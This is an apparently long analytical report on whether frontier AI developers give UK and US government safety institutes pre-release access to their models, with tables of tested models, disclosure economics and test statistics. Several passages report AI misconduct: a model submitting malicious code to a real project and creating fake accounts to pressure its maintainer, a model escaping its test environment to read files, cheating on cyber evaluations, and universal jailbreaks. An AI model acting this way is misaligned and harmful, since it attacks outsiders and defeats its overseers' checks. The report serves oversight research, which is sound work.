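
Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. In April, Fortune (2025) asked whether AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model. Google did not answer, although it had given AISI earlier Gemini models. It published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document that mentioned outside testers without naming them, according to TIME.

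On 29 August, 60 members of the British parliament accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns for digital rights. As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported, they asked Google to do three things:

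- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish safety reports on a fixed timetable
- name the government bodies and other outsiders that tested each model, with the dates

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It said that its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI, "as part of our development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". AISI had tested the model, but the statement would mislead most readers into thinking it had done so before release. Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after 25 March.

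PauseAI's background paper *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that the release broke Google's promises to governments and the public. Its argument is stronger on disclosure than on access. The Seoul text did not require Google to give AISI the model early, but it did require Google to explain how governments were involved in testing, if at all. Google took five months to do so and ignored a journalist's direct question before then. Its best defence is that the text set no deadline, but that is a weak excuse for delay when the promise was about transparency.

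Google also argued that the promise didn't apply yet. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would come with the full launch. But Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. If a company can call a release that large an experiment, it can postpone almost any duty that begins at deployment.

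Other developers have also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". It published the report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the campaign had focused on Google partly because DeepMind is in London. A late or missing report doesn't show whether a government institute had tested the model.

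Google's later record is better but still uneven. When it announced Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it said that AISI had received early access. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, released a few months later, it listed only private testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale AI risks, that it regarded 3.0 Pro as its last "new" flagship under its safety framework. That may explain the difference, although Google didn't give it as the reason. If it does, early access can depend on whether the developer considers a model new.

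### What the scorecards measure

The most detailed scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using fixed standards but deciding for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The overall grade is the average of the six. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

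These grades are weak evidence of whether a developer gives governments early access. Outside testing before release is one of 37 indicators, and a company can score well on it with only private testers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment, the area that includes outside testing, although Google's entry listed no government tester. Another indicator covers the Seoul commitments, but it mainly measures whether companies developed safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute also had to assume that company statements were true, which it acknowledged as a significant limitation.

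The evidence behind the grades is more useful. For each company's flagship model, the index lists the outside testers the company named in public documents or its survey answers. Only two of the nine lists include a government body. AISI tested Claude Opus 4.7, and both institutes tested GPT-5.5. Even these entries are imprecise. OpenAI credited AISI only with testing GPT-5.5's hacking ability in one sentence of its survey answer, but said in another that both institutes had also tested biology, chemistry and safeguards.

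Other trackers add little on this question. SaferAI rates companies' safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, both run by Zach Stein-Perlman, cover a wider range of conduct, but their latest major updates were in September 2025, according to the index.

### Meta, xAI and Mistral

Meta gives private testers a lot of access, but it named no government tester for its Muse Spark model. The eight outside organisations it named include Apollo Research, SecureBio and the security company Irregular. At least one received a helpful-only version, and the outside safety tests finished before Meta's staff began using the model widely. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after its staff had begun using that model widely.

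In June 2026 the US government was reportedly asking Meta to share its models for review (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*). OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting theirs, but an agreement with Meta was still unsigned (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). About two weeks later, on 9 July, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta launches flagship Muse Spark 1.1 model with multi-agent upgrades*). It is unknown whether either institute tested that version before its release. Meta evidently doesn't object to outside testing as such, so its reluctance probably has more to do with governments or the terms they offered.

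xAI has disclosed much less. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no safety report for it by late August. The system card for Grok 4.1 doesn't specify any outside testing before release. In 2026 xAI failed to return the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time since the index began. It signed an agreement with CAISI in May 2026, but NIST did not name any xAI model that the center had tested.

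Mistral signed the Seoul commitments too, but the index found no public mention of outside testing for Mistral Large 3. The company did not answer the survey either.

### Microsoft and Amazon

The index doesn't cover Microsoft or Amazon. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI, and Amazon has announced none. There is no clear public record of which of their own models a government institute tested before release.

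Both companies also sell other developers' models through their cloud services. If AISI has tested a Claude model that Amazon's customers use, for example, those customers benefit from the test, but it doesn't count as Amazon giving AISI early access to its own models.

### Chinese developers

Z.ai, which signed the Seoul promise as Zhipu AI, told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no independent testing before release. This disclosure arguably meets the promise better than Google's months of silence did. However, Z.ai also said it had not yet published a safety framework, which was the main thing it had promised at Seoul.

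DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the original Seoul signatories, so they had made no such promise. The index found no public mention of outside testing before the release of DeepSeek V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. The AI Security Institute has tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but both are open-weight models, so the tests don't show that the companies cooperated.

### Major releases from 2025 to August 2026

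The table covers 24 models. "None named" means the index's evidence on outside testing of that model includes no government tester. An institute may still have tested the model privately.

| Model | Developer | Release | AISI tested before release? | CAISI tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | No, received it after release | Unknown |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
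| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | Yes, safeguards | Yes, safeguards |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | July 2025 | Yes, safeguards | Yes, had early access |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Yes, safeguards | Unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 2025 | Yes | Unknown |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | Yes, by Google's account | Unknown |
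| Grok 4.1 | xAI | November 2025 | None named | None named |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | December 2025 | None named | None named |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | First half of 2026 | No, by Z.ai's account | No, by Z.ai's account |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | First half of 2026 | None named | None named |
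| Muse Spark | Meta | First half of 2026 | None named | None named |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | First half of 2026 | None named | None named |
| Qwen 3.5 Max | Alibaba | First half of 2026 | None named | None named |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | Tested, but timing unclear | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | First half of 2026 | Yes | None named |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | Yes | Yes |
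| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | Yes, according to a member of the Lords | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | Tested, but timing unclear | Unknown |

Every clear "yes" in the table belongs to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Anthropic probably looks especially good partly because it publishes more about its testers than most developers do.

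### Refusal, delay, shallow access and silence

When a system card names no government tester, possible reasons include that the developer refused access, gave it late, gave too little for a useful test, or gave it without telling the public.

Refusal is the hardest to prove, because outsiders rarely learn whether an institute asked for a model. The closest case is Meta in June 2026, when the US government was asking for its models and had no signed agreement. But a company that is still negotiating hasn't necessarily refused. Sometimes a model goes untested because the tester declines. METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it was short of staff and was already working with OpenAI on a longer study. A government institute with too many models to test might make the same choice.

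Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best documented case of delay. AISI got access to the model only after the public was already using it. A list of AISI's tests without dates would make Google look cooperative, so records of compliance need to show both when testers got each model and when the public did.

Shallow access is easy to miss because it still counts as access. The survey asked companies for the deepest access that any outside tester had received. OpenAI and Meta had each supplied a helpful-only model. Google had switched off the safety filters for Gemini 3.1 Pro but reported nothing deeper, so its testers may still have been using a model trained to refuse requests. Claude Opus 4.7 is a better example of access for a government tester. AISI could read the model's full written reasoning when it looked for signs of misalignment. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had mentioned this kind of access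 in their accounts of the 2025 tests.

Some access never becomes public. In its May 2026 announcement, CAISI named none of the models it had evaluated. The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that AISI worked with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before models were widely used, but named no developer. Tests probably took place in some of the cases that the table marks "none named" or "unknown".

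The institutes, like the companies, may prefer this silence. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, and gave some testing by AISI and CAISI as an example. But unless the public knows whether and when a test took place, it can't distinguish a developer that cooperated privately from one that gave the government no access.

### Has compliance improved?

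Of the four companies in Politico's report, only Google DeepMind had given AISI early access in April 2024. In the July 2026 index, Anthropic and OpenAI named government testers for their flagship models, while Google and Meta did not. The count rose from one company to two, but Google is no longer among them. This comparison is rough, because Politico reported on access and the index records what companies disclosed. Google also gave early access to Gemini 3 Pro, so judging it by one model understates its record.

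The evidence of improvement is stronger for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both repeatedly given AISI access to models before release since Politico's report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment evaluations.

For the rest of the industry, the claim of improvement is unproven. CAISI's agreements grew from two developers to five, but an agreement doesn't show that a developer handed over any particular model. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. This is a reason not to assume that voluntary promises get stronger with time, though it doesn't prove that these developers will give testers less access.

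The index's grades show no general improvement either. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, which covered eight companies, in December 2025. By July 2026 Meta had risen from a D to a D+, but OpenAI had slipped from a C+ to a C and xAI had fallen from a D to an F. These changes reflect many kinds of conduct besides testing.

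Even the best record of cooperation could be interrupted quickly. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, described the model's September release as the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI. That description overlooks Claude 3 but fits Anthropic's record since late 2024. Later that month, the White House asked for the US to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

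## What happens when another government asks developers to hold a model back?

In September 2026, news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had reviewed them. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. By 11 October the White House had reportedly dropped the request, and AISI later tested another unreleased Anthropic model. The episode showed that AISI's access depends on the US government as well as the developers.

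### The export restrictions of June

Anthropic launched two versions of one model on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for the public, with safeguards that pass requests on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure.

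Three days later the US government restricted exports of both. The Commerce Department worried that people could bypass the models' guardrails, according to Jones. The restrictions applied to any foreign national, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking customers abroad. It switched both models off worldwide, probably because it had no quick way to check every customer's nationality. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, according to the technology site tbreak.

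Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. An unnamed source cited in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* said that OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In July, two unnamed sources told CNBC that the government was now deciding which companies could use the most restricted models (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026). The White House called participation voluntary, but any developer that had seen Anthropic's newest products go offline had good reason to agree to the next request.

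AISI still tested Mythos 5 in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model's cyber safeguards were off during those tests. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to selected US organisations too. Limiting customers to US organisations therefore didn't automatically exclude British government testers.

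### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to expand access to other partners in the US and abroad "as quickly as possible". The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, and that the decision had caused concern in AISI and elsewhere in the British government. According to ITPro, the newspaper also reported that similar American organisations did get access.

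AISI did test GPT-6 Astra that week, with early access. Jones reports that OpenAI released the model on Thursday 3 September and classified its hacking ability as "critical". AISI had no early access to another of the most capable American hacking models, released two days earlier.

AISI didn't have access to Mythos 5.1, which its director, Henry de Zoete, has acknowledged, according to Stan. The reason is much less clear. The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and Anthropic gave no public explanation.

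The US government may have asked Anthropic to hold the model back, and later reporting favours this explanation. But AISI's July incident is another possible reason. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. Ticong reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards. If AISI's tests were among them, Anthropic had a safety reason of its own for withholding the next model. Other possible explanations are that Anthropic was short of time or had something to hide.

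Some evidence counts against concealment. Anthropic's system card for the two models reports several unflattering findings, including that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic also raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". A company trying to hide the model's faults would probably have left these out, though it could still have been hiding something worse.

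### What AISI could still test

Anthropic states in the system card that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights. They differ in their safeguards, which Anthropic relaxes for vetted Mythos users. From 1 September, AISI could therefore test much of Mythos 5.1 by using Fable 5.1 like any other customer.

For most abilities, testing Fable 5.1 is a reasonable substitute for testing Mythos 5.1. On a benchmark of 66 long computer tasks, in subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. paddo (2026) explains in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post on the release, that none of the tasks involved hacking. The gap arose because Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards misclassified some of them as hacking and passed them to Opus 4.8, which did worse. AISI could also test how well Fable 5.1 finds flaws in source code, since Anthropic allows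 every customer to use it for this, and could attack the public safeguards.

Testing Fable 5.1 doesn't work as a substitute for testing Mythos 5.1 on the abilities that worry governments most. When someone asks Fable 5.1 to write attack code, break into systems or analyse compiled programs, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a tester who requests a cyberattack will mostly measure an older and weaker model. In one set of attack tests that Anthropic reported, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests addressed to Fable 5.1. In a harder set, 64% of requests went to a weaker model. Every successful attack came from that model's answers, and none came from the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 gave directly. These results are useful for judging the public product, but they don't show what Mythos 5.1 would do for someone using it with its safeguards lifted.

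AISI therefore could not properly check some of Anthropic's most important statements about the model. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also said that the two models had the strongest hacking abilities of any it had released. It reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulated test, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. To check the first two statements properly, AISI would need a version with the relevant safeguards off, and it would probably need one for the third too.

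METR did test the new model, and its findings matched Anthropic's assessment that the model posed a low risk of dangerously speeding up AI research. This is outside evidence about that risk, but not about weapons or cyberattacks.

AISI also lost its chance to influence the launch, since it could test Fable 5.1 only once the public had it.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US testers had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had helped stop CAISI's public reports in June. Stan notes that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg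 on 25 September.

All three sources were anonymous, but they came from at least two governments and nobody has publicly denied the story, so the request was almost certainly made. Its wording, its date and the models it covered are less certain. Both companies declined to comment to at least one news organisation, and the White House did not reply.

The senior official gave two reasons. The US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and the developers were "American companies". The official also said that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

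The security argument has some merit. If a model can find flaws in software that American hospitals and power companies use, the government would want to fix those flaws before more people get the model. AISI's July incident also showed that a test itself can threaten outsiders. But AISI is an unlikely source of attacks on the United States, and it has repeatedly found weaknesses in American models that their developers then fixed. Holding a model back from AISI removes one of the best chances to find weaknesses before American customers use the model.

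The claim about a standing policy is harder to accept. AISI had reportedly tested Fable 5 before its launch in June, and the US government acted only after that launch. AISI also tested Astra before its release. That test would fit the policy if US officials had finished their own review of Astra first. If they had not, they either adopted the policy recently or applied it unevenly.

A request to wait can have the effect of a ban because AISI's test windows are so short. If a developer has a model ready for outside testing ten days before launch and the US review takes seven days, AISI gets three. If the review lasts until launch, AISI has no time to test the model before then, even though nobody has formally refused it access.

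The request may have affected several models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Kelly reported that AISI would not get to test the companies' new models, and presented this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. But the companies had already launched all three models when Politico published, so AISI could have tested whatever customers could use. It would have missed earlier access, and deeper access such as versions with safeguards off.

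### The reported reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the government, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the first public evidence of the reversal was an unconfirmed newspaper report.

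Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, summarises the Telegraph's account in more detail. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied the administration, and AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico's report mentioned only the first two, so the hold may have been wider than the public knew. Butcher also writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models and that this led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Politico described a request and reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. If officials first made the request after 1 September, it can't explain why AISI missed the Mythos 5.1 launch.

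Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the US restored access after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The hold may have been longer, because AISI was already without Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's story.

AISI's later work suggests that the reversal was real. On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published parallel investigations of the July incident, so they were still cooperating on an older model. AISI then tested Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model it had missed. This test is the strongest evidence, because AISI had pre-release access to a model from the same developer and series. Its December results also covered Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the unnamed DERWENT.

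The reversal removed the US government's objection but gave AISI no new rights. The developers could still refuse access, and the White House could again ask them to hold a model back before the next launch.

### Institutes with less influence than Britain's

AISI missed the test of at least one major model, even though Britain was in an unusually strong position to get its access back. Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government AI body in the world. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a British minister could take the problem directly to Washington. Prime Minister Andy Burnham met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before Politico's story.

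Most of the bodies that other countries have modelled on AISI have less to offer developers and fewer ways to complain if they are excluded. An institute with a dozen staff and no tests of its own can give a developer little help with its safeguards, so the developer would lose little if the White House asked it to exclude that institute and it agreed. The public might never find out, because journalists would have no regular series of earlier tests to compare against.

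The reported October decision also applied specifically to Britain. The Telegraph reported that AISI's access was reinstated after British lobbying, so Japan's and Canada's institutes may not be able to receive unreleased American models on the same terms.

Smaller institutes could reduce the problem by relying on AISI's results. Several already use Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. But sharing results would make them depend on AISI's access as well as their own, so a single request from Washington could leave them all without an independent test. They could still test public and open-weight models, but that would give no early warning about the best closed ones.

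### Why a missing test became harder to read

When a developer that normally submits its models for testing skips one, outsiders suspect a problem. Two economics papers from 1981 explain the logic of this suspicion, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose every seller of a used car can get a free and reliable inspection certificate, and buyers know this. The seller of the best car shows the certificate to get a higher price. Buyers then assume that a car without a certificate is no better than the average of the rest. That undervalues the second-best car, so its seller shows a certificate too. The third-best car's seller does the same, and so on, until only the worst car has no certificate. Buyers can therefore take a missing certificate as a sign of a bad car, even though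 no law requires sellers to disclose anything.

Testing a frontier model takes resources, the developer may not know about a flaw, and the institute may keep its findings private. A missing test therefore never proved that a model was bad, but it could still be strong evidence, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose 10% of new models have a serious flaw and developers know which ones. They withhold 80% of the flawed models from testers. They also withhold 5% of the sound ones, perhaps because they are short of time. Out of 2,000 models, 200 are flawed and 1,800 are sound. Developers withhold 160 of the flawed models and 90 of the sound ones, so a withheld model has a 64% chance of being flawed.

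Now suppose a government also holds back half of all models, chosen at random. These include 100 flawed models and 900 sound ones. Among the remaining 1,000, developers withhold 80 flawed models and 45 sound ones, as before. Testers miss 1,125 models in total, of which 180 are flawed. If outsiders can't tell who held a model back, the chance that an untested model is flawed falls to 16%.

| Out of 2,000 new models | Only developers withhold | A government also holds back half |
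|---|---|---|
| Withheld from testers | 250 | 1,125 |
| Flawed models among those withheld | 160 | 180 |
| Chance that a withheld model is flawed | 64% | 16% |
| Submitted to testers | 1,750 | 875 |
| Flawed models among those submitted | 40 | 20 |
| Chance that a submitted model is flawed | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The models are no safer in the second case. An untested model is less likely to be flawed because the government has added hundreds of sound models to the untested group. A submitted model still has a 2.3% chance of being flawed, but testers see only half as many flawed models and so have fewer chances to get them fixed.

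Instead of choosing at random, a real government would probably hold back the most capable models, which may also be the most likely to have serious flaws. But this makes little difference in the example. If the government held back every flawed model and half of the sound ones, the chance that an untested model is flawed would rise only from 16% to about 17%. How often the government intervenes matters much more. If it held back one model in ten at random, that chance would be 39%.

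The ambiguity also makes it easier for developers to hide problems. At 64%, withholding a model invites serious suspicion, but at 16% the model looks only a little worse than the average new model, so a developer with something to hide has less reason to submit it. The economist Ronald Dye made a similar point about company accounts in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If investors aren't sure whether a manager has any news to report, the manager can keep quiet about bad news without revealing that there is any. In the AI case, outsiders are unsure whether the developer was free to submit its model.

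The missing test of Mythos 5.1 is therefore weak evidence about the model. Before the summer of 2026, outsiders could reasonably have suspected that Anthropic was hiding something. By late September, they had another explanation, which an American official had partly confirmed.

Governments could restore most of the lost information by publishing a list of the models they ask developers to withhold. In the example, outsiders could then set aside the 1,000 models on the list, which have the ordinary 10% chance of a flaw. The 125 models that developers withheld on their own would again have a 64% chance. The government would have to publish the list itself, because a developer with a flawed model would have an incentive to falsely blame Washington for the missing test.

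## What can the tests confirm about a model's abilities and safeguards?

Tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability or that its safeguards have a weakness, but they can't prove that it has neither. If AISI or CAISI finds nothing, the model may be safe or the testers may have missed something. That result is more reassuring if the testers were likely to find any problem that existed. Their chance of finding one depends on their access, so when a developer limits access, a clean result is weaker evidence that its model is safe.

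### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model that breaks into a test network once has shown that it can, but one that fails ten times might still have succeeded with another attempt, better tools or more time. Likewise, one working jailbreak proves that a model's safeguards have a weakness, but if testers find none in a week, someone else might still find one, or they might with more time.

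Testers still have to check a model's successes, because a model can sometimes get the right answer without the skill they wanted to measure. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

A success also proves only that a model can do the task as the testers set it. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of whether models could copy themselves across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The institute warns that these tasks are simplified and that a model might fail at the real thing. Its evidence on biology is firmer because it confirmed in a laboratory that some model-written protocols were feasible. It also found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet.

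Clean results are harder to interpret because a test can miss an ability that a model has. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a new model has a certain dangerous ability. Suppose also that their test detects the ability in 60% of the models that have it and never gives a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have the ability, and the test catches 180 of them and misses 120. The other 700 models also get clean results, which makes 820 clean results. Of those 820, 120 have the ability, so there is still about a 15% chance that a model with a clean result has it. If the test caught the ability 95% of the time, it would miss only 15 models and the chance would fall to about 2%.

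If *p* is the chance before the test and *d* is the detection rate, the chance after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). The table gives some examples.

| Detection rate | Chance left if it was 10% before | Chance left if it was 30% before | Chance left if it was 80% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 23% | 74% |
| 60% | 4% | 15% | 62% |
| 80% | 2% | 8% | 44% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 2% | 17% |
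| 99% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4% |

A test that finds no sign of an ability is less reassuring when the model was likely to have it. If the previous model almost had the ability, testers might put the chance that the new one has it at 80% before testing. If a test that detects the ability 95% of the time then found nothing, the chance would still be about 17%. As models improve, an institute therefore needs stronger tests to provide the same reassurance.

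Testers don't know how often their tests would detect a hidden ability. One way to estimate this is to have someone else hide abilities in models and count how many the testers find. AISI used an exercise of this kind, called an auditing game, to compare ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform. It has also published a template for "inability" arguments, which developers can use to argue in a structured way that a model lacks offensive hacking abilities. Such an argument is weak unless there are good reasons to think the tests would have revealed those abilities.

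Developers sometimes acknowledge this problem. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Under OpenAI's framework, a model counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had not shown at that stage that Astra could do this, but the model had performed too well for the company to rule it out.

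### What makes a test more likely to find an ability

Removing the safeguards is probably the most important condition for testing dangerous abilities, because extra time cannot fully make up for a model's refusals.

Tools make a large difference too. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use tools and break a long task into steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving the scaffold and instructions for one leading model, without changing the model itself. The model's success rate on AISI's hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To succeed on a quarter of the tasks, it needed only about 13% as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) as before. Without those two weeks of work, testers would have underestimated the model. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which would not have been enough time for that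 work.

Testers also need enough computing power. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing changed how capable a model appeared, how difficult a task it could solve, and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. A developer that sets a low usage limit can therefore weaken a test without refusing any of the testers' requests.

The UK AI Security Institute says it may be underestimating what models can do. It often can't train a model further, doesn't give models as much computing power as they could use, and doesn't always build a scaffold for the particular model. These limits weaken its results when it doesn't find an ability, but they hardly affect its positive findings, since a model that succeeds under poor conditions has the ability.

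### How much do repeated clean trials prove?

Statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper limit on a failure rate when no failures have been observed. If a model passes all of *n* independent random trials, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 300 such trials, the limit is 1%. A model that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300, and one that failed more often would have a smaller chance.

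A 1% failure rate is not very low for a popular product, since it would mean 10,000 failures per million requests. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The same reasoning applies to abilities. For most of the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute gave each model ten attempts at each task. A model that failed all ten could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. A much lower rate would be enough for an attacker with a cheap model and plenty of time to keep trying.

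The rule requires independent trials. If testers ask ten questions 30 times each, the 300 answers don't count as 300 independent trials, because they cover only ten questions. When the institute calculates its margins of error, it therefore works out a success rate for each task and treats each task as a single observation.

The rule also assumes that future requests will resemble the ones in the test. That may be reasonable for ordinary customers, but attackers look for requests that get past the safeguards. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets past a filter. Testers who try 300 wordings at random have a 0.3% chance of finding one that works. An attacker whose software tries 300,000 at random has a 95% chance, and good attack software improves on that by learning from its failed attempts. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the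 best-defended systems.

A refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to an attacker's chances. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% still got through. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because similar ones tend to fail together, so the refusal rate is better for comparing the two models than for predicting whether an attack will succeed.

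### What AISI has found about safeguards

By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems and found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies explains that the team looks for universal jailbreaks because the harmful processes it worries about take many exchanges with a model, so a single answer would not be much use.

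These results prove that each system had a weakness when the institute tested it. A flawed safeguard can still be useful, because one that takes experts hours to break will stop many less skilled people. The institute therefore also measures how much expert effort a jailbreak takes.

Its best-known comparison covers two leading systems released six months apart. Testers tried to get each one to answer requests about biological misuse. An expert succeeded with the first in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

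The 40-fold figure is good evidence that developers can make safeguards much harder to break, but weak evidence that the industry has done so. The institute compared only two systems and didn't name them, so they may come from different companies. The figure is also for biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. The institute found less progress on other subjects, and basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems.

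Another expert might have found a jailbreak in less than seven hours, and someone who copies a finished one needs almost no time. But AISI's testers often have information about the safeguards that outsiders lack, so an equally skilled outsider might take longer.

More capable models don't automatically have stronger safeguards. The institute measured models' robustness to attacks from a public competition and compared it with their scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge. Differences in the scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. A company that claims its new model is safer because it is more capable therefore needs separate evidence of its safety.

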